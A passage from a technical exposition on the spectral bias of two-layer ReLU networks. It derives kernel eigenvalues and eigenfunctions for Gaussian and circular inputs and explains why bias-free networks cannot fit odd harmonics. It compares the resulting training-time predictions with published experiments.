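In 2021, Takeishi and colleagues tested the prediction on networks with 10,000 hidden units and d = 5, 10, 20 and 50. They drew random hidden weights, calculated J from the angle formula without sampling inputs, and computed its eigenvalues. The predicted values are as follows.

| d | Constant (once) | Linear | Quadratic, corrected | Quadratic, 2021 value |
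|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.875 | 0.25 (5 times) | 0.0227 (14 times) | 0.0318 |
| 10 | 1.671 | 0.25 (10 times) | 0.0133 (54 times) | 0.0159 |
| 20 | 3.263 | 0.25 (20 times) | 0.0072 (209 times) | 0.0080 |
| 50 | 8.037 | 0.25 (50 times) | 0.0031 (1,274 times) | 0.0032 |

For all four values of d, each group had the predicted number of eigenvalues. The researchers compared the sizes of the eigenvalues with the 2021 values, which are only rough for the quadratic group when d is small. With infinitely many units, the exact quadratic eigenvalue for d = 5 is 0.0244, so their reference value was 30% too high, while for d = 50 it was only 3% too high. They also found that most of the length of each predicted quadratic vector lay in the space spanned by the group's computed eigenvectors. In 2025 Ho and colleagues replaced the exact average over inputs with samples of 100 and 1,000 inputs for d =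 10, and the eigenvalues still came in the predicted order.

A network needs more than d(d+3)/2 hidden units for all three groups to show, since the groups have that many members. For d = 50 this is 1,325. The proof in the 2021 paper needs far more. For any tolerance δ, its theorem bounds the trace from above by (1 + δ)d/2. It also bounds the value of J along each predicted vector from below, by 1 − δ times the 2021 eigenvalue, with a further allowance for the quadratic group that vanishes as d grows. All of this holds with probability at least

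1 − CD/(δ²m), where D = (d+1)(d+2)(d²+3d+4)/8

and C is a constant that does not depend on d or m. D counts the pairs of predicted vectors, including each vector paired with itself, because the proof has to show that every vector has a length close to 1 and that every two are nearly perpendicular. Each of these inner products has a variance of at most C/m. By Chebyshev's inequality it strays from its mean by more than δ with probability at most C/(δ²m), and the proof adds up these probabilities over all D pairs.

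D grows like d⁴/8, so doubling d multiplies the required width by about 16 once d is large. The constant C must be at least 2, because the squared length of a linear vector has variance 2/m. With δ = 0.1, the bound is therefore above zero only if m exceeds 200D, which is 46,200 units for d = 5, 442,200 for d = 10 and about 176 million for d = 50. The four experiments used 10,000 units, so the theorem doesn't cover any of them at this tolerance, but the groups still appeared. The bound is loose because the proof uses only the variance of each inner product and treats the pairs as if their failures never coincided.

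Even if every pair of vectors is nearly perpendicular, the set may not be close to a true set of eigenvectors, because many small overlaps can add up over a thousand vectors. Takeishi and Takeuchi therefore bounded all the overlaps together. Their counterpart of D is d(d+1)(d+2)(d+3)/8, and its cube replaces D in the probability bound, so the width needed for the guarantee grows like the twelfth power of d. For d = 10, that width is more than ten billion units, a million times the width at which the groups appeared in the experiment.

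## Random hidden weights: which functions are fitted first

Ho and colleagues worked out which functions of the input belong to the three groups of weight directions, for networks with more than two inputs and in the limit of infinitely many hidden units. The constant group gives the length ‖x‖ of the input. The linear group gives the coordinates x₁, …, x_d. The quadratic group gives products x_a x_b/‖x‖ and differences of squares (x_a² − x_b²)/‖x‖. Gradient descent fits these functions in this order because their eigenvalues decrease from the first group to the last.

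The constant group is named after the constant term of the power series, but its function is a cone, zero at the origin and rising equally fast in every direction.

### The length of the input comes first

The eigenvector of the constant group gives hidden unit i the output weight ‖wᵢ‖/√d. The limit of the network's output follows in five steps.

1. With these output weights the network computes f(x) = Σᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x)‖wᵢ‖/√d.
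2. The entries of wᵢ have variance 1/m, so wᵢ = zᵢ/√m, where the entries of zᵢ have variance 1. The two factors of 1/√m combine, and f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ max(0, zᵢ·x)‖zᵢ‖/√d. This is an average over m independent random units.
3. By the law of large numbers, the average approaches its expected value as m grows. That value is the mean of max(0, z·x)‖z‖/√d over a single Gaussian vector z.
4. Write z as its length times its direction, z = ‖z‖u. The product becomes ‖z‖² max(0, u·x)/√d. The length and the direction of a Gaussian vector are independent, so the mean of the product is the product of the means. The mean of ‖z‖² is d, which leaves √d times the mean of max(0, u·x).
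5. The direction u is equally likely to point anywhere, so only the length of x matters, and the mean of max(0, u·x) is ‖x‖ times the mean of max(0, u₁). The first coordinate u₁ has a density proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2) between −1 and 1. Integrating gives a mean of B/(2π), where B = B(d/2, 1/2) is a value of the beta function, equal to √π Γ(d/2)/Γ((d+1)/2).

The limit is therefore

f(x) → (√d B/2π) ‖x‖.

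For d = 10, B is 0.8127 and the network computes 0.409‖x‖. The mean square of ‖x‖ over Gaussian inputs is d, so the mean square of this function is (dB/2π)² = 1.673, which is the exact eigenvalue.

The factor B/(2π) is the average output of a ReLU unit whose weight vector and input both have length 1. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) gives the same number, written with gamma functions, as the degree-0 coefficient of a ReLU network whose inputs lie on a sphere. Because each unit's average output over the Gaussian inputs is proportional to ‖wᵢ‖, the average gradient with respect to the output weights points exactly along the top eigenvector. Kühn and Rosenow derive the same alignment for large two-layer networks in which both layers are trainable.

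### Coordinates, products and differences of squares

In the linear group, the output weight of unit i is the l-th entry of wᵢ. By the law of large numbers, as before, the network's output becomes the mean of max(0, z·x)z_l. Ho and colleagues evaluate this mean with a chain of Gaussian integrals, but splitting max(0, t) into t/2 + |t|/2 is quicker. The |z·x|z_l/2 term changes sign when z becomes −z, so its mean is zero. The (z·x)z_l/2 term has mean x_l/2. The output is therefore x_l/2 for every d, and its mean square is exactly 1/4.

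For the quadratic group, the output weight of unit i is √(d+2) times the product of the a-th and b-th entries of wᵢ, divided by ‖wᵢ‖. Separating length from direction as before leaves the mean of max(0, u·x)u_a u_b. Rotating the axes so that x lies along the first one reduces this to two numbers: the mean of max(0, u₁)u₁², which is B/(π(d+1)), and the mean of max(0, u₁)u₂², which is half as large. Their difference multiplies x_a x_b/‖x‖, and the limit is

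f(x) → (d√(d+2) B / (2π(d+1))) · x_a x_b/‖x‖.

For d = 10, the coefficient is 0.407. A product of two coordinates has a much smaller mean square than the length does, so the eigenvalue is only 0.0138.

Rotating the a and b axes by 45 degrees turns x_a x_b into (x_a² − x_b²)/2, up to sign. The rotation leaves the distributions of weights and inputs unchanged, so Takeuchi and colleagues conclude that products and differences of squares share an eigenvalue. The d(d−1)/2 products and d − 1 independent differences together make up the (d−1)(d+2)/2 members of the group. Differences that share a coordinate, such as x₁² − x₂² and x₁² − x₃², are not orthogonal. To get an orthogonal set, Takeuchi and colleagues take x_a²/‖x‖ − ‖x‖/d for each of the first d − 1 coordinates and subtract 1/(√d + 1) times the same expression for the last coordinate.

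| Group | Function, scaled to mean square 1 | How many | Eigenvalue | For d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | ‖x‖/√d | 1 | (dB/2π)² | 1.673 |
| Linear | x_l | d | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| Quadratic | √(d+2) x_a x_b/‖x‖ and differences of squares | (d−1)(d+2)/2 | (dB/2π)²/(d+1)² | 0.0138 |

### Why these are exact eigenfunctions

In all three groups, the function of x has the same form as the rule for the output weights. Output weights proportional to ‖w‖ produce ‖x‖, weights proportional to w_l produce x_l, and weights proportional to w_a w_b/‖w‖ produce x_a x_b/‖x‖. If g is the rule, the mean of max(0, x·z)g(z) over Gaussian z is s·g(x) for a scale factor s. For d = 10, s is 1.293, 0.5 and 0.1176 for the three groups, respectively.

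This makes g an eigenfunction of the infinite-width kernel k(x, y), which is the mean of max(0, x·z)max(0, y·z) over z. The kernel's averaging operator multiplies k(x, y) by g(y) and averages over the inputs y, which are Gaussian too.

1. Average over y first, holding z fixed. The mean of max(0, y·z)g(y) is s·g(z), because y and z have the same distribution and enter the product y·z in the same way.
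2. Average over z. The mean of max(0, x·z) times s·g(z) is s²g(x).

The operator therefore multiplies g by exactly s². The eigenvalues in the table are the squares of 1.293, 0.5 and 0.1176.

Takeuchi and colleagues proved exactness by a longer route, using the kernel's power series. They showed that the remaining terms, all even powers of the cosine between x and y, do not mix the three groups. For ‖x‖, this holds because the average of an even power of the cosine over all directions of y is the same for every x. For x_l, the average of the power times y_l is zero because the power is even in y and y_l is odd. For x_a x_b/‖x‖, they averaged y_a y_b over the directions of y at a fixed angle to x, which always gives a multiple of x_a x_b. Their argument gives only ranges for the constant and quadratic eigenvalues. For d = 10, the ranges are 1.671 to 1.801 for the constant eigenvalue and 0.0133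 to 0.0153 for the quadratic, and both contain the exact values.

Dividing each function by ‖x‖ leaves a function of the direction of x alone: the constant 1, then x_l/‖x‖, then x_a x_b/‖x‖² and the differences of squares over ‖x‖². These are the spherical harmonics of degree 0, 1 and 2. Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) state in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* that with Gaussian inputs every eigenfunction of this kernel is a spherical harmonic of the direction multiplied by ‖x‖/√d. For inputs on the sphere, where ‖x‖ = 1, *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) had already given the decomposition into harmonics, crediting the eigenvalues to earlier work by Francis Bach.

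The eigenfunctions are all linear along any ray from the origin and differ only in how they vary with direction. The network fits slow variation with direction before fast variation, and in this sense it fits low frequencies first.

The result also depends on the symmetry of the inputs. As Ho and colleagues point out, the hidden weights alone determine the limiting functions, so the network computes 0.409‖x‖ along the first direction on any data. But these functions are eigenfunctions only if the input distribution looks the same from every direction, as the standard Gaussian does. On other data they can mix, and the order in which they are fitted can change.

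### Ten inputs and a step size of 0.1

With d = 10 and a step size of η = 0.1, the time constant 1/(2ηλ) is about 3 steps for ‖x‖, 20 steps for each coordinate and 360 steps for each of the 54 quadratic functions. This holds for a very wide network and enough examples for the average over the data to equal the average over the Gaussian.

The next 660 eigenvalues are equal and belong to the harmonics of degree 4, such as x₁x₂x₃x₄/‖x‖³. The first three groups leave 0.080 of the trace, so each of the 660 is at most 0.00012 and the time constant is more than 40,000 steps. The exact eigenvalue is the quadratic eigenvalue divided by (d+3)², which gives a time constant of about 61,000 steps.

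Takeishi and colleagues describe this progress by an effective number of parameters, which is the number of eigenvalues above 1/(2ητ) after τ steps of gradient descent. By then, training has essentially fitted the modes whose eigenvalues are well above this threshold and has barely fitted those well below it. The effective number is how many parameters training has used so far, however many output weights the network has. The table lists this number and the share of each group's squared error that remains.

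| Steps | ‖x‖ | Coordinates | Quadratic | Degree 4 | Effective number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6% | 60% | 97% | 100% | 1 |
| 100 | 0% | 0.6% | 76% | 99.8% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 98% | 65 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85% | 65 |
| 100,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19% | 725 |

The number grows from 1 to d + 1 to d(d+3)/2. A network with a million hidden units would go through the same stages at the same steps.

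Between fitting one group and the next, the error can stay almost level for a long time. Takeishi and colleagues identify these periods with the plateaus known from neural network training. For d = 10, the clearest plateau comes after the quadratic group. At 2,000 steps, only 0.4% of the quadratic error remains, compared with 97% of the degree-4 error, and thousands of further steps change little. There is no real plateau between ‖x‖ and the coordinates because their time constants differ only by a factor of 7.

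The gaps between eigenvalues widen as the input dimension d grows. For d = 100, the eigenvalue of ‖x‖ is 64 times that of a coordinate, the eigenvalue of a coordinate is 159 times the quadratic one, and the quadratic one is more than 10,000 times that of degree 4. The staircase is therefore sharp only in high dimensions. In 2021, *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-Dimensional Kernel Methods* simulated the continuous-time version of gradient descent on polynomial targets, using kernels that depend only on the inner product of the inputs. The error curves showed the predicted stages, but the dimension was too low for completely sharp steps.

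The largest eigenvalue limits the step size, so the quadratic time constant always exceeds (d+1)²/4 steps. This is 30 steps for d = 10 and 2,550 for d = 100. For degree 4, the lower bounds are about 5,100 and 27 million steps.

For example, suppose the target is x₁², still with d = 10, and the output weights start at zero. Of the target's mean square, 38% lies along ‖x‖, 58% along the quadratic functions and 4% outside everything the network can represent. After 20 steps the network computes roughly 0.33‖x‖, and 59% of the error remains. This output reflects the tendency of long inputs to have a large x₁², but hardly any of the dependence on direction. The network learns that dependence over the next thousand steps, which bring the error down to 7.7%. The error then levels off at 4.1%, and further training cannot lower it.

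Takeuchi and colleagues add that the number of examples needed to estimate an output-weight coordinate to a given accuracy is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. For d = 10, a quadratic coordinate therefore needs 121 times as many examples as the coordinate for ‖x‖. This requirement applies to the weights rather than the function, since errors along a direction with a small eigenvalue hardly change the output. If the sample is small, the eigenvalues also shift, which changes the time constants.

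### How close a finite network comes

Ho and colleagues tested the limiting functions on networks with 500, 10,000 and 100,000 hidden units and input dimensions of 10, 50 and 100. They drew random hidden weights, set the output weights to a predicted eigenvector and compared the network's output with the limiting function at 100 random Gaussian inputs. The table gives some of the mean absolute errors.

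| d | Hidden units | ‖x‖ | Coordinate | Square, x_a²/‖x‖ − ‖x‖/d | Product, x_a x_b/‖x‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 0.1344 | 0.1782 | 0.1739 | 0.1748 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.0159 | 0.0189 | 0.0140 | 0.0159 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.0058 | 0.0056 | 0.0045 | 0.0043 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0481 | 0.0986 | 0.0452 | 0.0613 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.0152 | 0.0198 | 0.0173 | 0.0202 |

The errors behave as the law of large numbers predicts. The output is an average of m random terms, each with a mean square of about d/2, so its random error should be about √(d/(2m)). For d = 10 and m = 100,000 units, this is about 0.007, which corresponds to a mean absolute error of about 0.0056.

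These errors have to be compared with the size of the functions. For d = 10, the average absolute value is 1.26 for the length function, 0.40 for a coordinate and 0.08 for a product, so the errors with 100,000 units are about 0.5%, 1.4% and 5%. For d = 100, the average absolute value of a product function is only 0.025. The error of 0.0202 with 100,000 units is 80% of that average, and the error with 10,000 units is more than twice that average. The simulation confirms the length and the coordinates in every dimension it covers, but the products only when d is small. Reducing the error to a tenth of a product function's root-mean-square size would take about 100πd(d+2) hidden units, which is 38,000 for d = 10 and 3.2 million for d = 100.

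However, the test is harsher than training. Most of the random error consists of ‖x‖ and the coordinates of x appearing in the output, because the predicted weight vectors are not quite perpendicular at finite width. The finite network's true eigenvectors are exactly perpendicular and their functions are uncorrelated over the inputs, so a true quadratic mode contains much less of ‖x‖ and the coordinates than the predicted one.

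### Functions that such a network never fits

This network cannot fit two kinds of target, however wide it is and however long it trains. In both cases the cause is the form of the network, not small eigenvalues.

The first limit is that a network without bias terms cannot represent a nonzero constant or the plain product x₁x₂. Multiplying the input by a positive number c multiplies every wᵢ·x by c, so f(cx) = c·f(x), whereas the constant stays the same and the product is multiplied by c². With Gaussian inputs in many dimensions, the resulting error is small because nearly all inputs have about the same length. For d = 10, the best fit to the constant 1 is 0.308‖x‖, which leaves 4.9% of the target's mean square. For d = 2, where the length varies much more relative to its average, 21% remains.

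The second limit concerns odd functions, which change sign when x becomes −x. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, the difference f(x) − f(−x) is linear in x for any choice of weights. The network's odd part is therefore linear and contains no harmonics of degree 3, 5, 7 and so on. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* accordingly sums only over degrees 0 and 1 and the even degrees. However large d is, the network's best fit to x₁³ is 3x₁, which leaves 40% of the target's mean square unfitted, and the network cannot fit any part of x₁x₂x₃.

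Adding bias terms removes both limits, but adding layers removes only the second. *Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks* (2023) proves that ReLU networks with two hidden layers and no bias terms can approximate any continuous function that scales with its input in this way, including the odd harmonics multiplied by ‖x‖.

A network can still fit a finite set of examples from a target it cannot represent. In a 2019 experiment, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* trained the output weights of a bias-free network with 2,000 random hidden units on 51 points from cos 3θ, a degree-3 harmonic on the circle. The network fitted all 51 points by combining waves of even frequency, but its output between the points was far from cos 3θ.

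## Inputs on a circle: the effect of bias terms

Without bias terms, gradient descent also cannot learn the odd harmonics when it trains the hidden weights instead of the output weights. Ronen Basri, David Jacobs, Yoni Kasten and Shira Kritchman showed this in 2019 in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*. They also showed that adding bias terms lets the network learn these harmonics, and they measured how training time grows with frequency. They worked mainly on the circle, where we can compute every eigenvalue by hand.

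Each input is a point x = (cos φ, sin φ), and the angles φ are spread evenly over the circle. The network is the two-layer ReLU network without bias terms. Its hidden weights start at Gaussian random values and gradient descent trains them, while the output weights stay at +1 or −1. In the kernel regime the relevant kernel is therefore the one for trained hidden weights. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ it equals

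h(θ) = cos θ (π − θ) / (2π), for θ between 0 and π.

### Why sines and cosines are the eigenfunctions

The kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, so the averaging operator weights the neighbours of every point on the circle in the same way. This makes the operator a convolution.

1. Apply the operator to g(ψ) = cos kψ. The result at φ is the average of h(φ − ψ) cos kψ over all angles ψ.
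2. Write ψ = φ − θ. The result is now the average of h(θ) cos(kφ − kθ) over all angles θ.
3. Split the cosine into cos kφ cos kθ + sin kφ sin kθ. Since h takes the same value at θ and −θ, the part with sin kθ averages to zero.
4. What remains is cos kφ times the average of h(θ) cos kθ. That average is the eigenvalue λₖ.

The same steps work for sin kφ, so each frequency k ≥ 1 has two eigenfunctions with the same eigenvalue. The argument doesn't use the ReLU, so any kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs has these eigenfunctions. Basri and colleagues credit the observation to a 2017 paper by Bo Xie, Yingyu Liang and Le Song. *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Kalvankar, 2026) starts from the same symmetry.

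For finitely many evenly spaced points, each row of the kernel matrix is the previous row shifted by one place, so sampled sines and cosines are exact eigenvectors, however few points there are. Uneven spacing breaks this symmetry. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) studies that case.

### The eigenvalues without bias terms

The product cos θ cos kθ equals half the sum of cos(k + 1)θ and cos(k − 1)θ. We therefore need only one family of integrals,

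Tⱼ = ∫ (π − θ) cos jθ dθ, from 0 to π.

For j = 0 this is π²/2. For other j, integration by parts gives 2/j² if j is odd and 0 if j is even. The eigenvalue is λₖ = (Tₖ₊₁ + Tₖ₋₁)/(4π²), where T₋₁ is the same as T₁. This gives four cases:

- constant: λ₀ = 1/π² = 0.101
- frequency 1: λ₁ = 1/8 = 0.125
- even k from 2 on: λₖ = (k² + 1) / (π²(k² − 1)²), which is 0.056 for k = 2 and 0.0077 for k = 4
- odd k from 3 on: λₖ = 0

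Basri and colleagues list the coefficients of the kernel's cosine series, which are twice these eigenvalues for every k ≥ 1.

The network does not always learn lower frequencies first here. With a step size of 0.1, it learns frequency 1 slightly faster than the constant, with time constants of 40 and 49 steps respectively. More seriously, it never learns frequency 3, although it does learn frequency 100, with a time constant of about 490,000 steps.

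Without bias terms, gradient descent fits frequency 1 before the constant if we train only the hidden weights. Training the output weights too adds 0.203 to the kernel's eigenvalue for the constant and 0.125 to its eigenvalue for frequency 1, so gradient descent fits the constant first. Training the output weights adds nothing to the eigenvalues for the odd frequencies from 3 on.

### Why the odd frequencies are missing

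As the previous section showed, f(x) − f(−x) is linear in x for any weights. On the circle, −x is half a turn from x. Half a turn leaves waves of even frequency unchanged and flips the sign of waves of odd frequency, so f(x) − f(−x) is twice the sum of the odd-frequency waves in f. A linear function on the circle has the form a cos φ + b sin φ, which contains only frequency 1. Therefore, f contains no odd frequencies above 1.

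Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, prove the same limit without any condition on the inputs, and also for leaky ReLUs, which scale negative inputs down instead of setting them to zero.

Basri and colleagues proved, for evenly spread inputs, that a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms cannot fit odd frequencies above 1. They calculated the frequencies in a single unit, which is max(0, cos φ) up to rotation and scale. For odd k, the integral of cos φ cos kφ over the half of the circle where the unit is on is half the integral over the full circle, which is zero unless k = 1.

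The limit holds even if training moves the hidden weights far from their initial values. It also explains why an earlier positive result leaves out odd powers above 1. Arora and colleagues proved that a bias-free network can learn the powers (β·x)ᵖ of a linear function for p = 1 and for even p, and bounded the number of examples it needs. *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (2021) shows that such a network cannot learn the powers 3, 5, 7 and so on.

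Networks with a second hidden layer escape this limit. Zhang and colleagues give a simple example of a nonlinear odd function that such a network can compute, σ(σ(x₁) − σ(x₂)) − σ(σ(−x₁) − σ(−x₂)), where σ is the ReLU.

### How a network can fit samples of a wave it cannot represent

In the experiment with 2,000 random hidden units, the network matched all 51 sample points of cos 3θ but not the wave between them. This can happen because the points are evenly spaced. At each point, 51θ is a whole number of turns, so cos 3θ has the same value as cos 48θ and cos 54θ. Waves that agree at every sample point are called aliases. The network can use these two aliases because their frequencies are even. They complete 48 and 54 cycles around the circle, so they differ from cos 3θ between the sample points.

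For comparison, Basri and colleagues fitted 51 points sampled from cos 4θ. The nearest aliases have frequencies 47 and 55, which are odd, so a network without bias terms can't represent them. The network therefore fits the points with frequency 4, which also matches the target between them.

The outcome depends on whether the number of points is odd or even. With 50 evenly spaced points, the aliases of frequency 3 (47, 53 and so on) are all odd, so the network cannot fit even the training points. This is consistent with the theorem of Arora and colleagues that a wide enough network can fit any labels if no two inputs are parallel. The theorem does not apply here because each of the 50 points has its exact opposite in the data, and opposite inputs are parallel.

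With an odd number n of points, the network can fit the samples, but only very slowly. The eigenvalue of a sampled wave is the sum of the eigenvalues of all its aliases. When gradient descent trains the hidden weights, this sum is about 1/(4n²) for low odd frequencies from 3 on. For 51 points that is about 0.0001, some 80 times smaller than the eigenvalue of frequency 4, and adding data makes it smaller still. These sums are the smallest eigenvalues of the whole matrix. Consistent with this, Basri and colleagues found numerically that the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues looked like low odd frequencies.

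They also trained the hidden weights of a bias-free network with 4,000 units on 1,001 points. The network made no significant progress on odd frequencies of 3 and above, and they stopped these runs after 1,800 steps. This matches the formula, which gives a reduction of less than 1% in the squared error after 1,800 steps at their step size. In practice, a network trained this way fails to fit these frequencies on the training points as well.

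### What bias terms add

A bias term lets each unit switch on and off along a line that need not pass through the origin. We can treat it as a hidden weight on an extra, constant input coordinate. Basri and colleagues replace x by (x, 1)/√2, which also has length 1, so each unit computes max(0, (w·x + b)/√2). The biases b start at zero, and gradient descent trains them together with the hidden weights.

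The new kernel follows from the derivatives. If a unit is on at x, the derivative of the output with respect to w is proportional to x, and with respect to b it is proportional to 1. The inner product of the derivatives at x and y therefore contains x·y + 1 in place of x·y. Since the biases start at zero, the probability that a unit is on at both inputs is still (π − θ)/(2π). With the factor ½ from the scaling, the kernel is

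with bias terms: h(θ) = (1 + cos θ)(π − θ) / (4π).

This is the average of the old kernel and a new one, (π − θ)/(2π), which comes from the biases alone. The integrals Tⱼ give the new kernel's eigenvalues, which are 1/4 for the constant, 1/(π²k²) for odd k and 0 for even k ≥ 2. The biases therefore add the odd frequencies from 3 on, which the hidden weights lack. Both kernels contain the constant and frequency 1.

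The on/off pattern of a single unit explains why the two sets of frequencies complement each other. As φ goes around the circle, the unit is on for half a turn and off for the other half. This square wave is the derivative of the unit's output with respect to the bias, and it consists of a constant and odd frequencies. The derivative with respect to a hidden weight is the same square wave multiplied by cos φ or sin φ. This multiplication shifts each frequency up and down by one, so the constant becomes frequency 1 and the odd frequencies become even.

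The table lists the eigenvalues of both parts and the time constants for a step size of 0.1.

| Frequency | Hidden weights alone | Biases alone | Both (half the sum) | Time constant without bias terms | Time constant with bias terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1013 | 0.2500 | 0.1757 | 49 | 28 |
| 1 | 0.1250 | 0.1013 | 0.1132 | 40 | 44 |
| 2 | 0.0563 | 0 | 0.0281 | 89 | 178 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.0113 | 0.0056 | never fitted | 888 |
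| 4 | 0.0077 | 0 | 0.0038 | 653 | 1,306 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0041 | 0.0020 | never fitted | 2,467 |
| 6 | 0.0031 | 0 | 0.0015 | 1,634 | 3,268 |

With bias terms, the eigenvalues fall strictly as frequency rises, including beyond the frequencies in the table. The eigenvalue is (k² + 1)/(2π²(k² − 1)²) for even k ≥ 2 and 1/(2π²k²) for odd k ≥ 3. Each even eigenvalue lies between those of its two odd neighbours because (k − 1)² < k² + 1 < (k + 1)². So "low frequency first" holds exactly on the circle for a two-layer ReLU network whose hidden weights and biases are trained.

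With bias terms, the even frequencies from 2 on take twice as long to fit as in the bias-free network, but only because of the factor 1/√2 in the input. Without that factor, every eigenvalue with bias terms would be twice as large. Those even frequencies would then have the same eigenvalues in both networks, and the bias terms would only speed up the fitting of the other frequencies.

The starting values of the biases have a small effect. If the biases start at Gaussian random values like the hidden weights, the angle between the extended inputs (x, 1) determines how likely a unit is to be on at both inputs. For nearby points that angle is about θ/√2. This makes the eigenvalues at high frequencies about 29% smaller, but they still fall as 1/k².

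### Where the k² comes from

The 1/k² decay comes from a corner in the kernel at θ = 0, where its slope drops by 1/π. Integrating by parts twice shows that this corner contributes 1/(2π²k²) to the eigenvalue at frequency k, and that the smooth parts of the kernel contribute terms that shrink faster than 1/k².

Without bias terms, there is a second corner of the same size at θ = π, where two inputs are opposite each other. Its contribution is positive for even k and negative for odd k, so it adds to the first corner's contribution at even frequencies and cancels it at odd ones. With bias terms, the factor 1 + cos θ is zero at θ = π and removes the second corner, which leaves 1/(2π²k²) for every frequency.

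If gradient descent trains only the output weights, the kernel is flat at its peak, with no corner. Its eigenvalues on the circle are 2/(π²(k² − 1)²) for even frequencies k, so training time grows as the fourth power of the frequency. Training time grows at the same rate in the one-dimensional network with fixed switching points.

The tangent kernels of deeper networks keep the corner at zero angle, so their eigenvalues still fall roughly as 1/k² with frequency k. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, computed tangent kernels with bias terms for depths of 2, 3, 5 and 10 on 5,000 evenly spaced points. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the eigenvalues against frequency was between −1.98 and −1.99 for frequencies from 125 to 625. Depth raises all the eigenvalues, roughly in proportion to its square, but leaves the ratios between them at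 high frequencies the same. In the kernel regime, adding layers therefore does not help a network learn high frequencies sooner relative to low ones. On spheres of higher dimension, the eigenvalues fall faster than 1/k².

### Measured training times

Since a mode's time constant is proportional to 1/λₖ, the training time should grow as k². Basri and colleagues tested this in 2019 on 1,001 evenly spaced points, using a single wave as the target in each run. For frequencies up to about 30, they counted the training steps until the error fell to 5% of its starting value, then fitted a power of k to the counts.

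| Network | Units per hidden layer | Step size | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, no bias terms | 4,000 | 0.01 | 2.15 |
| Two layers, bias terms | 4,000 | 0.01 | 1.94 |
| Five hidden layers, bias terms | 256 | 0.05 | 1.94 |
| Residual network, ten hidden layers | 256 | 0.01 | 2.11 |

A residual network has connections that skip layers. For the two-layer network with bias terms, the published version of the paper gives 1.93 instead of 1.94. In these experiments the circle was randomly oriented in a 30-dimensional space, which doesn't change the angles between the inputs or, therefore, the predicted eigenvalues.

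All four exponents are close to 2, and the deviations are what one would expect. For even frequencies the exact prediction is (k² − 1)²/(k² + 1), which grows faster than k² at first. It rises by a factor of 7.4 from frequency 2 to frequency 4, and by 4.6 from 4 to 8. A single power law fitted to this curve has an exponent slightly above 2, as it did for the network without bias terms. Basri and colleagues report that training took slightly longer than predicted at the lowest frequencies, which they attribute to the random starting weights. This delay flattens the curve and lowers the fitted exponent, which may be why two of the values are below 2.

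Another experiment trained the network to separate the points where cos kθ is high from those where it is low, leaving out the points in between. It used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which the mode-by-mode formula does not cover. A residual network with ten hidden layers gave an exponent of 2.34.

The researchers multiplied the theoretical curves by a constant to match the measurements, so the comparison tests how fitting time grows with frequency but not how long any one frequency takes to fit. Each target was a single wave, so the runs also do not test whether the network learns several waves in the same target independently.

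The theorem behind the formula does not apply to these networks either, because they are too narrow. Arora and colleagues require a width of at least a constant times n⁷/λ⁴, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of their matrix. For an odd number n of evenly spaced points and no bias terms, λ is about 1/(4n), so the required width grows as n¹¹. For 1,001 points it is about 10³⁵ units, even with the constant and all other factors set to 1. The networks in the experiment had 4,000 units, so the k² law holds far outside the range where the theorem guarantees it.

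### Two waves in one target, and a gap in the data

People often use a figure from the same paper to illustrate spectral bias. The target is the sum of two sine waves with frequencies 4 and 14. After 50 epochs (passes through the training data), the network's output follows the frequency-4 wave, and it matches the whole target only after about 22,000 epochs.

This example shows the order in which the network learned the two waves, but it does not test the k² law. The eigenvalues for frequencies 4 and 14 differ by a factor of about 15, with or without bias terms, whereas the two learning times differ by a factor of about 450. If the slow wave's squared error had fallen to 5% of its initial value after 50 epochs, the formula would predict the same for the fast wave after about 730 epochs. But Basri and colleagues give no error threshold for either time, and the 22,000 epochs probably reflect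 a much closer fit.

In a second example, a network was trained on 32 points on the circle, with a stretch where there were none. Across the gap, the network continued a slow wave that fitted the rest of the data, rather than taking the most direct path between the points on either side. A more direct path, although fairly smooth, would have contained some high frequencies that the network did not need to learn in order to match the points.

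### How many examples a wave needs

High frequencies also need more data. Arora and colleagues proved a bound on a trained network's error on new inputs, for any loss that stays between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction does. The bound's main term is √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n), where y is the list of targets and H is the kernel matrix without the factor 1/n. If the target is cos kθ on evenly spaced points, this term simplifies to √(1/(nλₖ)). For a network with bias terms and odd k from 3 on, it is about 4.4k/√n.

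As Basri and colleagues point out, the bound thus grows in proportion to the frequency. If the frequency doubles, keeping the bound the same takes four times as many examples. The bound is also very loose. With 1,001 examples, it is 0.42 for frequency 3 and exceeds 1 from frequency 8 on, where it is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

Ganguli and Constantinescu find the same power for regression with the tangent kernel, which is what an infinitely wide network in the kernel regime computes after very long training. For a target with no frequencies above K, they show that a number of examples proportional to K² is enough to reach a given accuracy.

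## Inputs on a high-dimensional sphere: both layers trained

A circle has two waves for every frequency, but the number of degree-k harmonics on a sphere in d dimensions grows roughly as d^k. In high dimensions, this growth slows the learning of high-degree functions far more than their frequency alone would.

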